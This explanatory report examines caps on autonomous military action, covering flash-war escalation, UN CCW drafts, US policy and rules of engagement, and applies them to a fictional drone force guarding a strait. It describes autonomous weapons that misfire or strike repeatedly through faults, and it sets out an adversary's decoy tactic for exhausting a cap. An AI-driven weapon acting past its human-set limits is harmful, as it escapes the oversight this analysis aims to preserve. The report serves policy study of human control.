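# Rate Limits and Escalation Thresholds on Autonomous Military Action

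## What a cap on autonomous military action is, and why it is proposed

An action cap is a limit on what an autonomous military force may do before a person must approve more. The force might be a group of drones, robotic boats or other armed machines that, once people activate them, can select and attack targets without a human choosing each one. The machines act on their own until they reach the cap, then stop and wait for a decision. Writers on military AI propose such limits mainly to guard against escalation, in which a small clash grows into a larger war.

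Machines that choose their own targets are already in use. On July 6, 2026, Russian drones hit a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators who examined wreckage from the strikes on the city found drones with cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times. They think an operator programs such a drone to fly to a place such as a gas station, and that the software picks the exact point to hit, such as a propane tank, as the drone approaches. About six drones flew together without transmitting. Experts believe these were the first people Russia has killed without a human in the loop, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). This account comes largely from Ukrainian officials and experts,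 and the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three. Ukraine is testing its own target-selecting systems in Crimea.

A drone with no antenna cannot receive an approval, so any limit on it has to be in place before launch. For a one-way drone, the limit is partly physical because it can strike only once, so whoever launches six has allowed at most six strikes. Caps matter more for machines that carry several weapons, come back to rearm, and run the same software in large numbers.

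### Terms and a running example

An action cap can be a rate limit or an escalation threshold. A rate limit caps the number of actions of a given kind within a time window. An escalation threshold is a line, such as a border or a new class of target, that the force may not cross even once without approval. The approver is the person with authority to permit an action beyond the cap. Caps apply to escalatory actions, meaning acts the other side is likely to see as widening or intensifying a conflict.

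Most caps limit the number of engagements. An engagement is one use of force against one target or group of targets. Under this loose definition, two missiles fired at one launcher, or one missile fired at a convoy of eight trucks, could count as one engagement or several. A cap sets a definite limit only if it specifies how to count such cases.

Take a fictional force of 60 uncrewed aircraft and boats that guards a strait. Without approval, the force:

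- may make at most 4 strikes across the border in any 6 hours;
- may not strike a new target class;
- may not engage within 50 km of a listed nuclear site.

The limit on strikes is a rate limit, and the other two are escalation thresholds. The limit of 4 strikes applies to the whole force; 4 for each craft would come to 240. The rule doesn't require the strikes to be spread out, so the force could make all 4 in the first minute and then none for six hours.

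In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), the defense analyst Paul Scharre sorted autonomous systems by how much control people keep over them. A semi-autonomous machine stops after each task and waits for a human to approve the next one ("in the loop"). A supervised machine carries on unless a person halts it ("on the loop"), and nobody can step in while a fully autonomous machine works ("out of the loop"). A cap combines these levels of control. The strait force may operate with humans on or out of the loop for its first 4 cross-border strikes, but it needs a human in the loop for the fifth.

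A cap also differs from a circuit breaker, which stops action altogether, as when an exchange halts trading because prices are moving too fast. After its fourth strike, the strait force still patrols, tracks ships and engages targets on its own side of the border, whereas a circuit breaker would end those engagements too. A cap is also usually triggered by the force's own actions, which its owner can count without anyone's cooperation, while an exchange's breaker reacts to the state of the whole market.

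### Flash war

Most of these proposals stem from the fear of a flash war, a conflict in which opposing automated systems respond to each other faster than people can intervene. The term was in print by April 2015, when *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (2015) appeared in Defense One. The essay includes an example from online bookselling, in which two Amazon sellers let software set the price of a textbook on fly genetics. One program always set its price at 1.27059 times the rival's, and the other at 0.9983 times. Either rule is harmless alone, but together they multiply the price by about 1.268 every round. From a starting price of $100, for example, about 52 rounds are enough to reach the $23.6 million that the book cost in April 2011.

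Such a loop keeps growing whenever the two sides' response ratios multiply to more than one. If the responses are strikes instead of prices, and each side's software fires two for every one it receives, a single stray strike brings 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 in reply, for a total of 63 strikes in six moves. If one side has the strait force's cap, the opponent's stray strike draws 2 in reply, the opponent answers with 4, the strait force fires the 2 it has left, and the opponent answers with 4 more. The exchange then ends after 13 strikes.

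So a cap on one side is enough to break the loop if the opponent only acts in response. If the opponent intends to keep attacking, the capped side uses up its allowance and the attacks continue. Defense One described the same problem for two countries whose cyber defenses automatically hack back at each other: people who noticed the spiral could end it by switching off their own system, but the first country to do so would be exposed.

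Scharre developed the idea through an analogy with the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when automated trading helped drive the Dow Jones index down nearly 10 percent within minutes. Scharre concluded that because rivals do not share their algorithms, nobody can test beforehand how the algorithms will interact, and a rival who works out how one behaves can exploit it. Scharre also noted that the analogy is limited because markets have regulators who can impose a halt. In war "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'", so militaries would have to build their own fail-safes. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre called a speed limit on warfare an appealing idea but admitted not knowing how anyone would implement it. An action cap is much narrower than a speed limit on warfare because it slows only one side's use of one kind of act.

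### The argument for caps, premise by premise

The argument for a cap is roughly that autonomous forces act fast, opposing forces interact in ways nobody can predict, people notice trouble late, and some of what happens in the meantime cannot be undone, so a force should have to stop and ask for human approval before it has done much. Some of these premises are better supported than others.

The evidence that combat can move too fast for people is solid only in air defense. Missiles and rockets can arrive faster and in greater numbers than human crews can handle, and Scharre counted more than 30 nations whose air defenses had a supervised autonomous mode for that reason. The evidence is weaker elsewhere. Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* (September 2026) credits the US military's Maven system with speeding up targeting decisions tenfold, but this is a commentator's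 figure, and people still make the decisions, using the system. Whole battles at machine speed remain a forecast. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that Chinese scholars call the prospect a "battlefield singularity" and some Americans call it "hyperwar". Scharre told 80,000 Hours that it might be several decades away. Autonomy also doesn't by itself mean speed. The drones over Zaporizhzhia flew a programmed course to a gas station, and the published account doesn't describe them reacting to a Ukrainian machine.

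The premise about interaction rests almost wholly on analogy with book and share prices, where simple automated rules have combined badly. None of the works discussed here cites a case of two opposing weapon systems interacting in this way. CNAS noted that drones had been involved in escalatory incidents in the East and South China Seas, in Syria and in the Strait of Hormuz, but it did not attribute those incidents to autonomy. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical border-patrol weapon that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. The scenario is plausible, but it involves only one autonomous weapon.

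The reason for a cap with the best military evidence is that people may notice an error only after a system has acted on it. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a Tornado and an F-18. People were in the loop both times but did not see the error until the missiles had hit. According to Scharre, the crews could still regain control afterwards and keep single accidents from turning into mass fratricide. Because a person had to authorize each engagement, the crews were in effect working under a cap of one engagement per authorization.

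Scharre used cases like this to develop the concept of "damage potential", the harm a failing system can do before a person can correct it. This concept provides the strongest justification for a cap. Damage potential depends on what the weapon does and where, how fast it engages, how much ammunition it carries, how far it reaches and how long correction takes. A software flaw in one machine is probably present in every identical machine, so Scharre adds up the damage potential of all those operating at once. This is a good reason to count strikes across the whole strait force rather than separately for each craft.

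Scharre gives a list and no formula, but for strikes of similar size the arithmetic is short. If a force strikes *r* times an hour, people need *t* hours to notice and stop it, and it carries *M* weapons, then the number of wrong strikes before anyone intervenes is at most

min(*r* × *t*, *M*).

A cap of *N* adds a third term:

min(*r* × *t*, *M*, *N*).

Suppose a fault makes the strait force strike across the border every two minutes, and its commanders need half an hour to understand what is happening. In that time the force makes 15 strikes without a cap and 4 with one. If the commanders understand within six minutes, the force has made only 3 strikes and the cap has had no effect. A cap is therefore useful when commanders are slow to understand the situation compared with the rate of fire, but it does not make the first 4 strikes correct.

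Better software and testing can make failures less likely, and a cap would limit the damage from those that still occur. Scharre argues that even a low error rate can produce many mistakes when a system is used often enough. The Patriot systems in Iraq could have had millions of encounters with friendly aircraft, so an error rate of one in 10,000 would mean hundreds of mistakes.

Some military acts are plainly irreversible, and the market analogy understates their danger, because the flash crash was severe but temporary, while the loss of a patrol boat is permanent. It is less certain that an irreversible act will set off a wider war. Scharre observed that the Patriot shootdowns, tragic as they were, did not change the course of the war. A mistaken strike on another state's territory in peacetime might be quite different, but that is a political judgment, and caps on border crossings and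 nuclear sites rely on it much more than on any claim about computers.

A related argument is that machines may not understand orders as soldiers do. Human troops can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and in 2021 CNAS held that even the most advanced AI had no ability to follow guidance that broad. That claim is now dated, and in the 80,000 Hours interview the host, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that language models already seem able to take in context and the stakes. Scharre allowed that such systems might come to understand the consequences of their actions, but he was cautious about relying on it. A cap is useful on either view because a simple count still works if the software's judgment turns out to be poor.

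The former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, is more skeptical of the alarm about escalation. Writing mainly about nuclear weapons, Horowitz finds that there is not yet enough evidence for an empirical assessment, and that many arguments for AI-driven escalation assume militaries will act against their own interests. Militaries want weapons that work and test them, and leaders dislike tying their hands in a crisis. This is a fair objection to the more lurid scenarios but a weaker one to caps, because a leader who wants to keep control of escalation has good reason to want strikes beyond the cap to wait for a human decision.

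Caps may also target the wrong systems. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018) wrote a fictional history in which American and Chinese leaders authorize a limited nuclear exchange after a flash war, although neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons. If a conflict escalates quickly because commanders follow software's advice, a limit on what machines may do alone never takes effect. Human approval at the cap could fail similarly, because a hurried approver might accept whatever the software recommends.

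### An automatic trigger for every side

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, by Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton, proposes arms treaties that would require every military AI system, including advisory software, to carry a circuit breaker. The breakers would be tied to an "escalation metric", a running measure of how intense a conflict has become. The paper suggests basing the metric on the growth in the number of combatants, the spread of battlefronts and the variety of weapons in use. If the fighting escalated too quickly, the breakers would pause or scale back offensive action on all sides. Surveillance and reconnaissance would continue, so that commanders could see what was happening and decide what to do.

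By the definitions above, this is a circuit breaker that is also partly a cap, since "scaling back" leaves some of the force operating. Brown, Gould and Hamilton only sketch the idea. They give no formula for the metric and no trigger value, and they leave the Pentagon to model escalation and test such breakers in simulation. Their inputs also look too slow. Intelligence staffs can take hours or days to agree on how many combatants are in the field, and a flash war would be over before then.

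Brown, Gould and Hamilton acknowledge two difficulties. One is that war has no central exchange. The New York Stock Exchange can halt trading for everybody, but no one has that authority over two armies. They propose a treaty, and cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as proof that states can cooperate on this scale. The precedent is not close, because inspectors can count shells and visit factories, whereas an army could change a line of software the day after they left. A cap that a state puts on its own force needs no exchange or treaty, but it restrains only that state.

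The other difficulty is that an aggressor may take what it wants in steps too small to set off the breaker. Brown, Gould and Hamilton would design the metric to detect subtler aggression and would let defenders respond in proportion. A one-sided cap is perhaps even more vulnerable, because the number is fixed and an opponent may learn it. An opponent that knew the strait force's rule could send four cheap decoys to the far side of the border, wait for the force to spend its strikes on them, and start the real operation while the force was waiting for approval to make a fifth. Brown, Gould and Hamilton accept that defenders might suffer short-term tactical defeats and think this is worth it to keep a skirmish from becoming a war, though the government that owns the strait may disagree.

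## Checking what law and policy already require

Anyone writing a cap for a force like the one in the strait should first check whether a treaty, statute or military policy already contains one. None of the main texts on autonomous weapons gives a number for such a cap. A United Nations draft would have states limit the number of engagements, and American policy requires a weapon to stop or get further operator input in certain cases. Neither is a law, and governments were rewriting both in 2026.

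### The UN draft of December 2025

The draft comes from Geneva, where the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. The CCW is a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a text. In 2023 they gave a group of governmental experts three years to formulate "elements of an instrument", meaning material for a possible later agreement.

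The *Rolling text* of December 18, 2025, a working draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), comes closer than any other international text to describing an action cap. Under paragraph 7B of Box III, states should make sure that the people responsible for such a weapon can anticipate and control its effects, including by restricting the scale of the operation. Scale covers the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and "the number of engagements that LAWS ...".

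Those four items match the rule for the strait quite well, with its limits of 4 strikes and 6 hours, its border and nuclear perimeter, and its bar on new target classes. But the draft leaves whoever applies it to set the figures, define an engagement, and decide who approves action beyond the limit. It also doesn't tie the number of engagements to time, so a state could allow 200 engagements on a 30-day mission, let the force make all of them in the first hour, and still have limited both number and duration.

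Under paragraph 7C, which matters almost as much for a cap, states should ensure that a system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. If the allowance of 4 strikes is a mission parameter, the software may not raise it to 8 on its own when the fighting gets heavier.

This had little legal force, because paragraph 7 concerns what states "should" do and the group had agreed on the wording only provisionally. The draft is firmer where it restates international humanitarian law (IHL), the law on how parties to a conflict may fight. It prohibits using an autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects in attack as IHL requires. A cap on engagements can help a state meet that duty, because a commander can foresee the effects of 4 engagements more easily than those of 400, but the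 law doesn't specify what the cap should be.

### What became of it in 2026

By July 2026 the measures on human control had moved to paragraph 36 of a draft final report. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for IHL, urged states in August to keep subparagraphs (a) to (d) as detailed as they were. On September 3 the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented a revision. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he described one of the control measures as essentially in line with the group's 2023 report, with some clarification to make it operational.

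He didn't say what the measure contained, but the limits on scale are a likely candidate. The 2023 report, summarized in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), already called on states to limit target types and the duration and scope of operations. Returning to that language could have kept those limits but dropped the reference to the number of engagements.

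On the last day, American and Russian diplomats, each side with about ten lawyers, rewrote more of the text in a closed meeting so fast that smaller delegations could not keep up, according to Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a Xinhua summary of reporting by The Washington Post. They removed requirements that systems work predictably and reliably. They also removed a provision for people to review AI-identified targets before a strike, which was the closest the text came to human approval. The group adopted the report by consensus, officially on September 4, although the meeting ran into the early hours of the next day.

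It is uncertain whether the words "number of engagements" survived. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists the main cuts, and limits on engagements are not among them. Hours before adoption, Türkiye put on record its reading of paragraph 36(d), which evidently dealt with mission parameters, so at least part of the detailed list was still there. This is modest evidence that the limits on scale survived in some form, but it does not establish the exact words. A drafter can safely cite the phrase as draft language from December 2025, but should check paragraph 36 of the official report, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, before calling it agreed language.

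Even if the text contains the phrase, it is not legally binding. France reminded the other delegations that the text was not a treaty. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations and that paragraph 36(d) still allows autonomous functions within mission parameters a human has authorized beforehand. A cap is compatible with that reading because it would be one of those parameters.

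The report then went to the CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from November 16 and ended early on November 21. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a pro-treaty account, describes how the wording was weakened during the last night. At about 2:00 the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 both had been removed. The conference decided only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its legal status unsettled. A ceiling on autonomous engagements would be a restriction, so the final mandate lacks the words that most plainly covered it. States may still propose a ceiling, but any state can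 block it because the mandate requires consensus.

### American policy and the Senate bill

The United States has had its own rules since 2012. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last updated in 2023, requires that the design of an autonomous weapon let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Another clause works somewhat like a cap, requiring a weapon to complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area that fit the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get additional operator input before continuing.

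The directive already includes the basic mechanism of an action cap, which is to stop at a boundary and ask. But the commander chooses that boundary, and it limits only time and place. If the strait force's commander intends strikes anywhere on the far shore for the next six hours, 60 strikes there satisfy the clause as well as 4 do. The additional input can also come from the operator already running the mission, whereas a cap on cross-border strikes would probably need approval from someone more senior.

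The directive is internal policy that binds the American military, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without Congress. In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that ordered an update within 90 days, but by late September the government had not published one, as Tan reports. Several provisions of the 2023 version resemble those that American diplomats helped to remove from the UN text that month. That is a reason not to design a cap that depends on the clause on time and area staying as it is.

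Congress may write the "appropriate levels" standard and the directive's review process into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defense bill for fiscal year 2027 on June 10, 2026, that would do so. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the standard has lacked a clear definition, and that the committee tried to supply one by listing required features. Under the draft, human operators must be able to supervise a system and to intervene or terminate its action. Fail-safes must allow manual control, controllers must receive adequate monitoring data, and the system must keep records of how it selected its targets. The draft would also set up a repository of incidents.

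That list includes no limit on the number of engagements, and the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Still, a cap would need most of the listed features to work, because nobody can hold a force to 4 strikes without a way to stop it and a record of what it has hit. Another provision, which would require autonomous weapons to comply with the rules of engagement, may be more useful. If a commander wrote a cap into those rules, a weapon that exceeded it would violate a statutory requirement as well as an order.

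The committee's June draft will bind the Pentagon only if both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it. Clauses often change before then, so a drafter should work from the final act rather than the June draft.

### Whether existing law is enough

The American government's objection to fixed standards applies directly to caps. Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani set out its case in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The government argues that IHL already requires human judgment when a force distinguishes combatants from civilians, weighs civilian harm against military gain, and takes precautions. It also argues that a fixed threshold would be arbitrary when applied to very different systems and would hamper forces whose adversaries observe no such limits, and that commanders and operators remain accountable with or without one. In March 2026 the American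 delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

Russia takes a similar view. At a September preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and said states should choose their own methods of control.

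The objection that fixed lines are arbitrary is sound for a single worldwide number. A cap of four engagements in 6 hours would cripple a ship's defense against incoming missiles, and might be far too high for a strike drone near a foreign capital. The objection is much weaker against a cap that one commander sets for one force on one mission, because that commander is using the flexible judgment the United States defends. Software can also track whether a force has reached a numerical cap, which it can't do for a standard like "appropriate levels of human judgment."

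Mako and Al-Thani doubt that the flexible standard works at high volume. They point to Israel's Lavender system, which generated tens of thousands of potential human targets in Gaza from October 2023. Operators reportedly spent about twenty seconds on each before authorizing a strike, a pace of 180 an hour. People approved those strikes, so a cap on what machines do alone would not have applied. But the case shows that a requirement for human judgment may mean little if it doesn't limit how many judgments a person has to make. Mako and Al-Thani's suggested remedies include tiered controls for high-risk functions, and an escalation threshold could be one such tier.

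On the other side are the ICRC and most governments. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favor of opening negotiations, 70 of them CCW parties. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that support some binding instrument and about a dozen that oppose one. Austria has warned that without common rules, national approaches and interpretations will vary widely. If two neighbors count engagements differently, neither can tell from the other's conduct whether the other is keeping to its cap.

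According to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), users of an autonomous weapon will probably not know who or what it will strike, or when and where. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons designed or used to target people and limits the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The limit would exclude objects whose status can change, such as a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning but may be an ordinary bus again by the time a weapon reaches it.

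### Lawful strikes can still escalate

That last proposal shows how much protecting civilians differs from preventing escalation. Suppose the strait force finds a neighbor's warship at anchor across the border, with no civilians nearby. The ICRC would consider the ship among the safer targets for an autonomous weapon, but it is among the most dangerous politically, because sinking another state's warship can start a war. Conversely, a strike on the force's own side of the border might kill civilians unlawfully without provoking another state.

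The UN draft, the directive and the Senate bill focus on lawful targeting, reliable weapons and human responsibility, and to varying degrees they all neglect escalation. The limit on engagements in paragraph 7B of the UN draft could slow a conflict between states, but it is included as a way to control a weapon's effects, and the draft does not mention escalation. The final UN report may have moved further from the subject because, according to Human Rights Watch, it narrows the scope from all international law to IHL alone. The rules on whether a state may use force against another are in the UN Charter, which is outside IHL.

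One provision of the Senate bill does deal with escalation. It would prohibit the use of autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", in effect setting an escalation threshold that allows zero such decisions by autonomous systems. The ban covers only the most extreme act, and the committee left out a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well. The strait force carries no nuclear weapons, so the ban would not stop it from firing a conventional missile at a radar beside a nuclear site. The force's 50 km limit would have to come from its own government.

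## Starting from the approval rules human forces already use

Governments already use rules of engagement to limit what human crews may do. These orders set when, where and how a unit may use force. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference for US Army lawyers, lists three purposes for the rules: guiding deployed units, helping with planning, and controlling the transition from peacetime to combat. An action cap has a purpose close to the third.

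Most of the published detail is American, but the British naval officer Alan Cole and others prepared the Sanremo handbook on rules of engagement as a reference for any nation.

### One aircraft under three orders

Air-defense crews work under a weapons control status, an order that sets how sure they must be before they fire. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-01* (2020), its manual on air and missile defense, defines three:

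- **Weapons hold:** crews may fire only in self-defense or on a superior's order.
- **Weapons tight:** crews may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile. This is the normal status.
- **Weapons free:** crews may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly.

Suppose a jet appears 150 km from the strait and flies straight toward the force at 900 km an hour. It will arrive in ten minutes. It transmits no identification code, and nobody aboard answers the radio.

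Under weapons hold, the force can track the jet, report it and send an aircraft to look at it, but cannot fire unless the jet attacks or the force is ordered to fire. Under weapons free, the force may shoot at once, because nothing shows that the jet is friendly.

The result under weapons tight depends on the commander's "hostile criteria", the conditions for treating an aircraft as an enemy. The Army's examples include starting an attack, appearing to be in an attack posture, and failing to give a friendly identification code. If the commander has adopted only the first two, the force cannot fire on the jet yet, but adding the third lets it fire while the jet is still ten minutes away, which makes weapons tight almost the same as weapons free. A drafter who writes "weapons tight" into a cap therefore settles very little without also writing the criteria.

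The jet may also be harmless. The main American rules are the Standing Rules of Engagement, which the Joint Staff issued in 2005 and the Department of Defense (2023) released with heavy redactions. Before firing at an aircraft in self-defense, commanders are supposed to consider whether it is civilian, in distress, lost, hijacked or carrying a defector. When feasible, a pilot should inspect it up close, taking care not to alarm anyone aboard. Someone has to program software to account for these possibilities, which human crews consider even when their orders are loose.

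A commander can apply a status to a single area, period, weapon or type of aircraft. The strait force could be under weapons free against cruise missiles and weapons hold against helicopters at the same time.

### Hostile acts, hostile intent and declared enemies

The standing rules rest on three ideas. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against American forces or the people and property they protect, or force that would stop American forces from doing their job. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force of either kind. A declared hostile force is one that a proper authority has named as an enemy, and units may attack it without waiting for it to do anything.

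Software can easily check a declaration because it amounts to an entry on a list. The force must still recognize members of the enemy unit, though. A hostile act usually leaves evidence, such as a missile launch, but the evidence can mislead. For example, a boat that explodes may have hit a mine that has been drifting for years.

Hostile intent is much harder because it depends on what somebody plans to do. Commanders are expected to weigh intelligence and the political situation along with what they can see, and the standing rules state that no list of actions will define hostile intent in every case. Even "imminent" is open to interpretation, since it does not necessarily mean immediate. A speedboat that turns toward one of the strait force's vessels at 40 knots may be attacking it or smuggling cigarettes. A drafter could substitute a test of speed and distance that software can apply,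 but would have to decide in advance how many smugglers the force may fire on by mistake.

The standing rules let a commander use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a superior has restricted or reserved it. Superiors set these limits through numbered "supplemental measures." Measures 001 to 099 need the defense secretary's approval. Measures 100 to 199 need approval from a combatant commander, one of the senior officers who run American operations in a region or a function such as cyber operations. Subordinate commanders may use higher-numbered measures unless a superior withholds them. A few actions, such as using American units to defend another country's forces, need authorization from the president or the defense secretary.

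The same document sets the opposite default for military support to civil authorities inside the United States, where any weapon or tactic that the rules do not already approve needs the defense secretary's permission. A cap needs both defaults, so the strait force may make up to 4 strikes across the border on familiar kinds of target, but it needs approval before striking a new kind.

Two unredacted sample orders show how a reserved measure can be written as a number. In an imaginary border war between two American allies, Yellow and Purple, a regional command orders its forces to stay at least 50 nautical miles (93 km) from both coasts. After the fighting dies down, a second order removes the distance limit but keeps an instruction to warn American merchant ships away. Each order has a serial number, and staff must make sure that the whole force is working from the latest order. The strait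 force's 50 km perimeter could be set by the same kind of order, and all 60 of its craft would also need to work from the latest version.

### Lists, and who may approve an exception

American forces also keep lists that limit what they may attack. *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), a Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction that the Pentagon has since replaced, distinguishes two kinds. A no-strike list covers hospitals, schools, embassies, dams and other places that the law of war usually protects. A restricted-target list covers lawful military targets that commanders have placed off limits to certain kinds of attack, sometimes for political reasons. Each entry on the restricted list gives the restriction, the reason for it, the command or agency that requested it, and the person who can approve an attack.

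The restricted-target list is a better model for an escalation threshold than the no-strike list. A neighbor's anchored warship is a lawful target, so it doesn't belong on a no-strike list, but it could go on a restricted list, with the risk of war as the reason and the defense minister as the approver.

The no-strike list would include only some of the nuclear sites needed for the 50 km rule. Analysts start the list by searching a database for certain category codes, and the only nuclear entry among the core codes is for power plants. The search would miss an air base that stores nuclear warheads because the base is a military target, even though a strike there could be far more escalatory than one on a power plant. The government would have to draw up its own list of nuclear sites.

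No-strike lists also protect the object but not its surroundings. Under the American instruction, a commander may attack a lawful target beside a protected site after weighing the likely civilian harm. NATO's targeting doctrine (NATO, 2016) calls for "particular care" near entities on the no-strike list, but software cannot apply that phrase without a distance. The strait force's rule sets the distance at 50 km, so every engagement within an area of about 7,850 square kilometers around each site needs approval, including many that would not alarm anyone.

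The process for changing a no-strike list is worth copying. Forces must check each target against the latest list before they attack. A command may add an unverified site to protect it while analysts confirm the details, but normally only the combatant commander or a designated representative can decide to remove a site. The strait force could apply the same rule by letting its software add protected sites but never delete them.

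American forces may skip the formal change of status when intelligence confirms that an enemy is using the site for a military purpose and there is little time to strike, or when troops are taking fire from the site. Both exceptions make sense for soldiers pinned down by a gunman in a school. They make less sense for uncrewed boats, whose loss a government can accept, and a drafter should copy them only after deciding that they are needed.

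Expected civilian harm can also send a decision up the chain of command. Under the 2015 instruction, analysts estimated how many civilian casualties an attack would cause. If the estimate exceeded a cutoff in the rules for that operation, the target counted as "sensitive" and went to higher officials for review, in some cases the defense secretary or the president. The Pentagon removed the cutoff from its doctrine in 2018, Defense Daily reported. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that commanders need such a number as a "forcing mechanism" for discussing how much civilian harm is acceptable. A cap on strikes could force a similar discussion about escalation before the fifth strike.

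Software can easily compare an estimate with a cutoff, but the estimate is uncertain. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told commanders not to treat these figures as exact. They generally wanted the imagery behind them to be no more than 90 days old, but even imagery that recent can miss a new refugee camp, since one can appear in a week.

In air defense, the authority to fire also depends on the type of target. A senior commander may keep the authority to engage aircraft or ballistic missiles but delegate it in advance to the crews that shoot down rockets and small drones, because they cannot wait for permission.

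### Conditions for the strait force

The table turns each of these gates into a condition for the strait force. The approvers and the casualty figure are examples.

| Gate for human forces | Condition for the strait force | How well it converts |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons control status | Stay at weapons tight unless a commander changes the status | Cleanly, once the hostile criteria are fixed |
| Standoff distance | No engagement within 50 km of a listed nuclear site without approval | Cleanly |
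| No-strike list | No attack on a listed hospital, dam or embassy | Cleanly, if the coordinates are right |
| Restricted-target list | No attack on a foreign warship unless the defense minister approves | Cleanly, once the force has identified the ship |
| Reserved measure | No attack on a new target class unless the regional commander approves | Cleanly, if the classes are defined |
| Declared hostile force | Strike across the border only at units on a signed list | Cleanly for the list, less so for recognizing the unit |
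| Civilian-harm threshold | Refer any strike with an estimate above 5 casualties | Partly: the comparison is simple, the estimate is not |
| Hostile act | Return fire at a craft that has fired | Partly: sensors can misread an accident |
| Hostile intent | Ask a person whether an approaching craft is a threat | Poorly: it depends on judgment |

The approval conditions that are easy to automate are those a person can judge beforehand, recording the result as a status, a list or a line on a map. The software then only has to look up the answer. That answer may be out of date, which is why human forces put so much work into serial numbers and keeping lists current.

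*FM 3-01* and the no-strike instruction deal mainly with whether a target is hostile or protected, but another Pentagon manual addresses escalation more directly. According to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online*, commanders who select targets must consider how the adversary is likely to react to losing them. A commander can't record the answer in advance, because it depends partly on what else has happened that day. A neighboring state that ignores the loss of one radar may treat the loss of a sixth as the start of an invasion.

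### What the gates do not count

Every condition in the table applies to one engagement at a time. If the rules permit one strike on a declared enemy's missile launcher, they permit forty such strikes, and the last has to meet the same conditions as the first. The civilian-harm threshold also applies to each strike separately. Twenty strikes, each expected to cause 3 civilian casualties, would add up to 60, but none would exceed a threshold of 5, so none would go to a higher commander.

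The published American rules contain no general provision that tightens control after a set number of engagements. The Pentagon blacked out nearly all the numbered measures when it released the standing rules, so such a provision may exist in secret. But the definitions of hostile act, hostile intent and weapons control status are public, and none includes a count.

Adding a cap would require few new procedures. After the strait force's fourth cross-border strike, its status beyond the border could change automatically from weapons tight to weapons hold, whereas currently a commander makes that change after looking at the situation. The force could still defend itself, as crews may under any status, and it could make a fifth strike if the approver ordered one. The U.S. Army would describe this as a move from decentralized control, in which headquarters watches and steps in when necessary,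 to centralized control, in which a unit must ask first.

The Army also has an order, "engage hold," that prevents a Patriot or THAAD missile-defense battery in automatic mode from automatically engaging a specified target. Operators use it mainly to avoid firing twice at the same target, so it doesn't limit the total number of engagements. But it shows that a human order can block an automatic engagement without switching off the whole system.

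The drafter must also decide what happens to weapons already in the air when permission runs out. Under the Army's "cease fire" order, missiles in flight may continue to their target, while "hold fire" requires crews to stop them if they can. For the strait force, the choice matters most when several craft fire at nearly the same moment and the fifth missile has launched before the count reaches 4.

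Political leaders have sometimes controlled the number of strikes directly, as in Operation Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of North Vietnam that began in March 1965. By the middle of that month, it consisted of one mission a week, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rolling Thunder*. In July, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara recommended increasing sorties, or single flights by one aircraft, to 4,000, according to a chronology in *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 a*. An Air Force history published by the Department of Defense describes the purpose as putting pressure on Hanoi "slowly and progressively".

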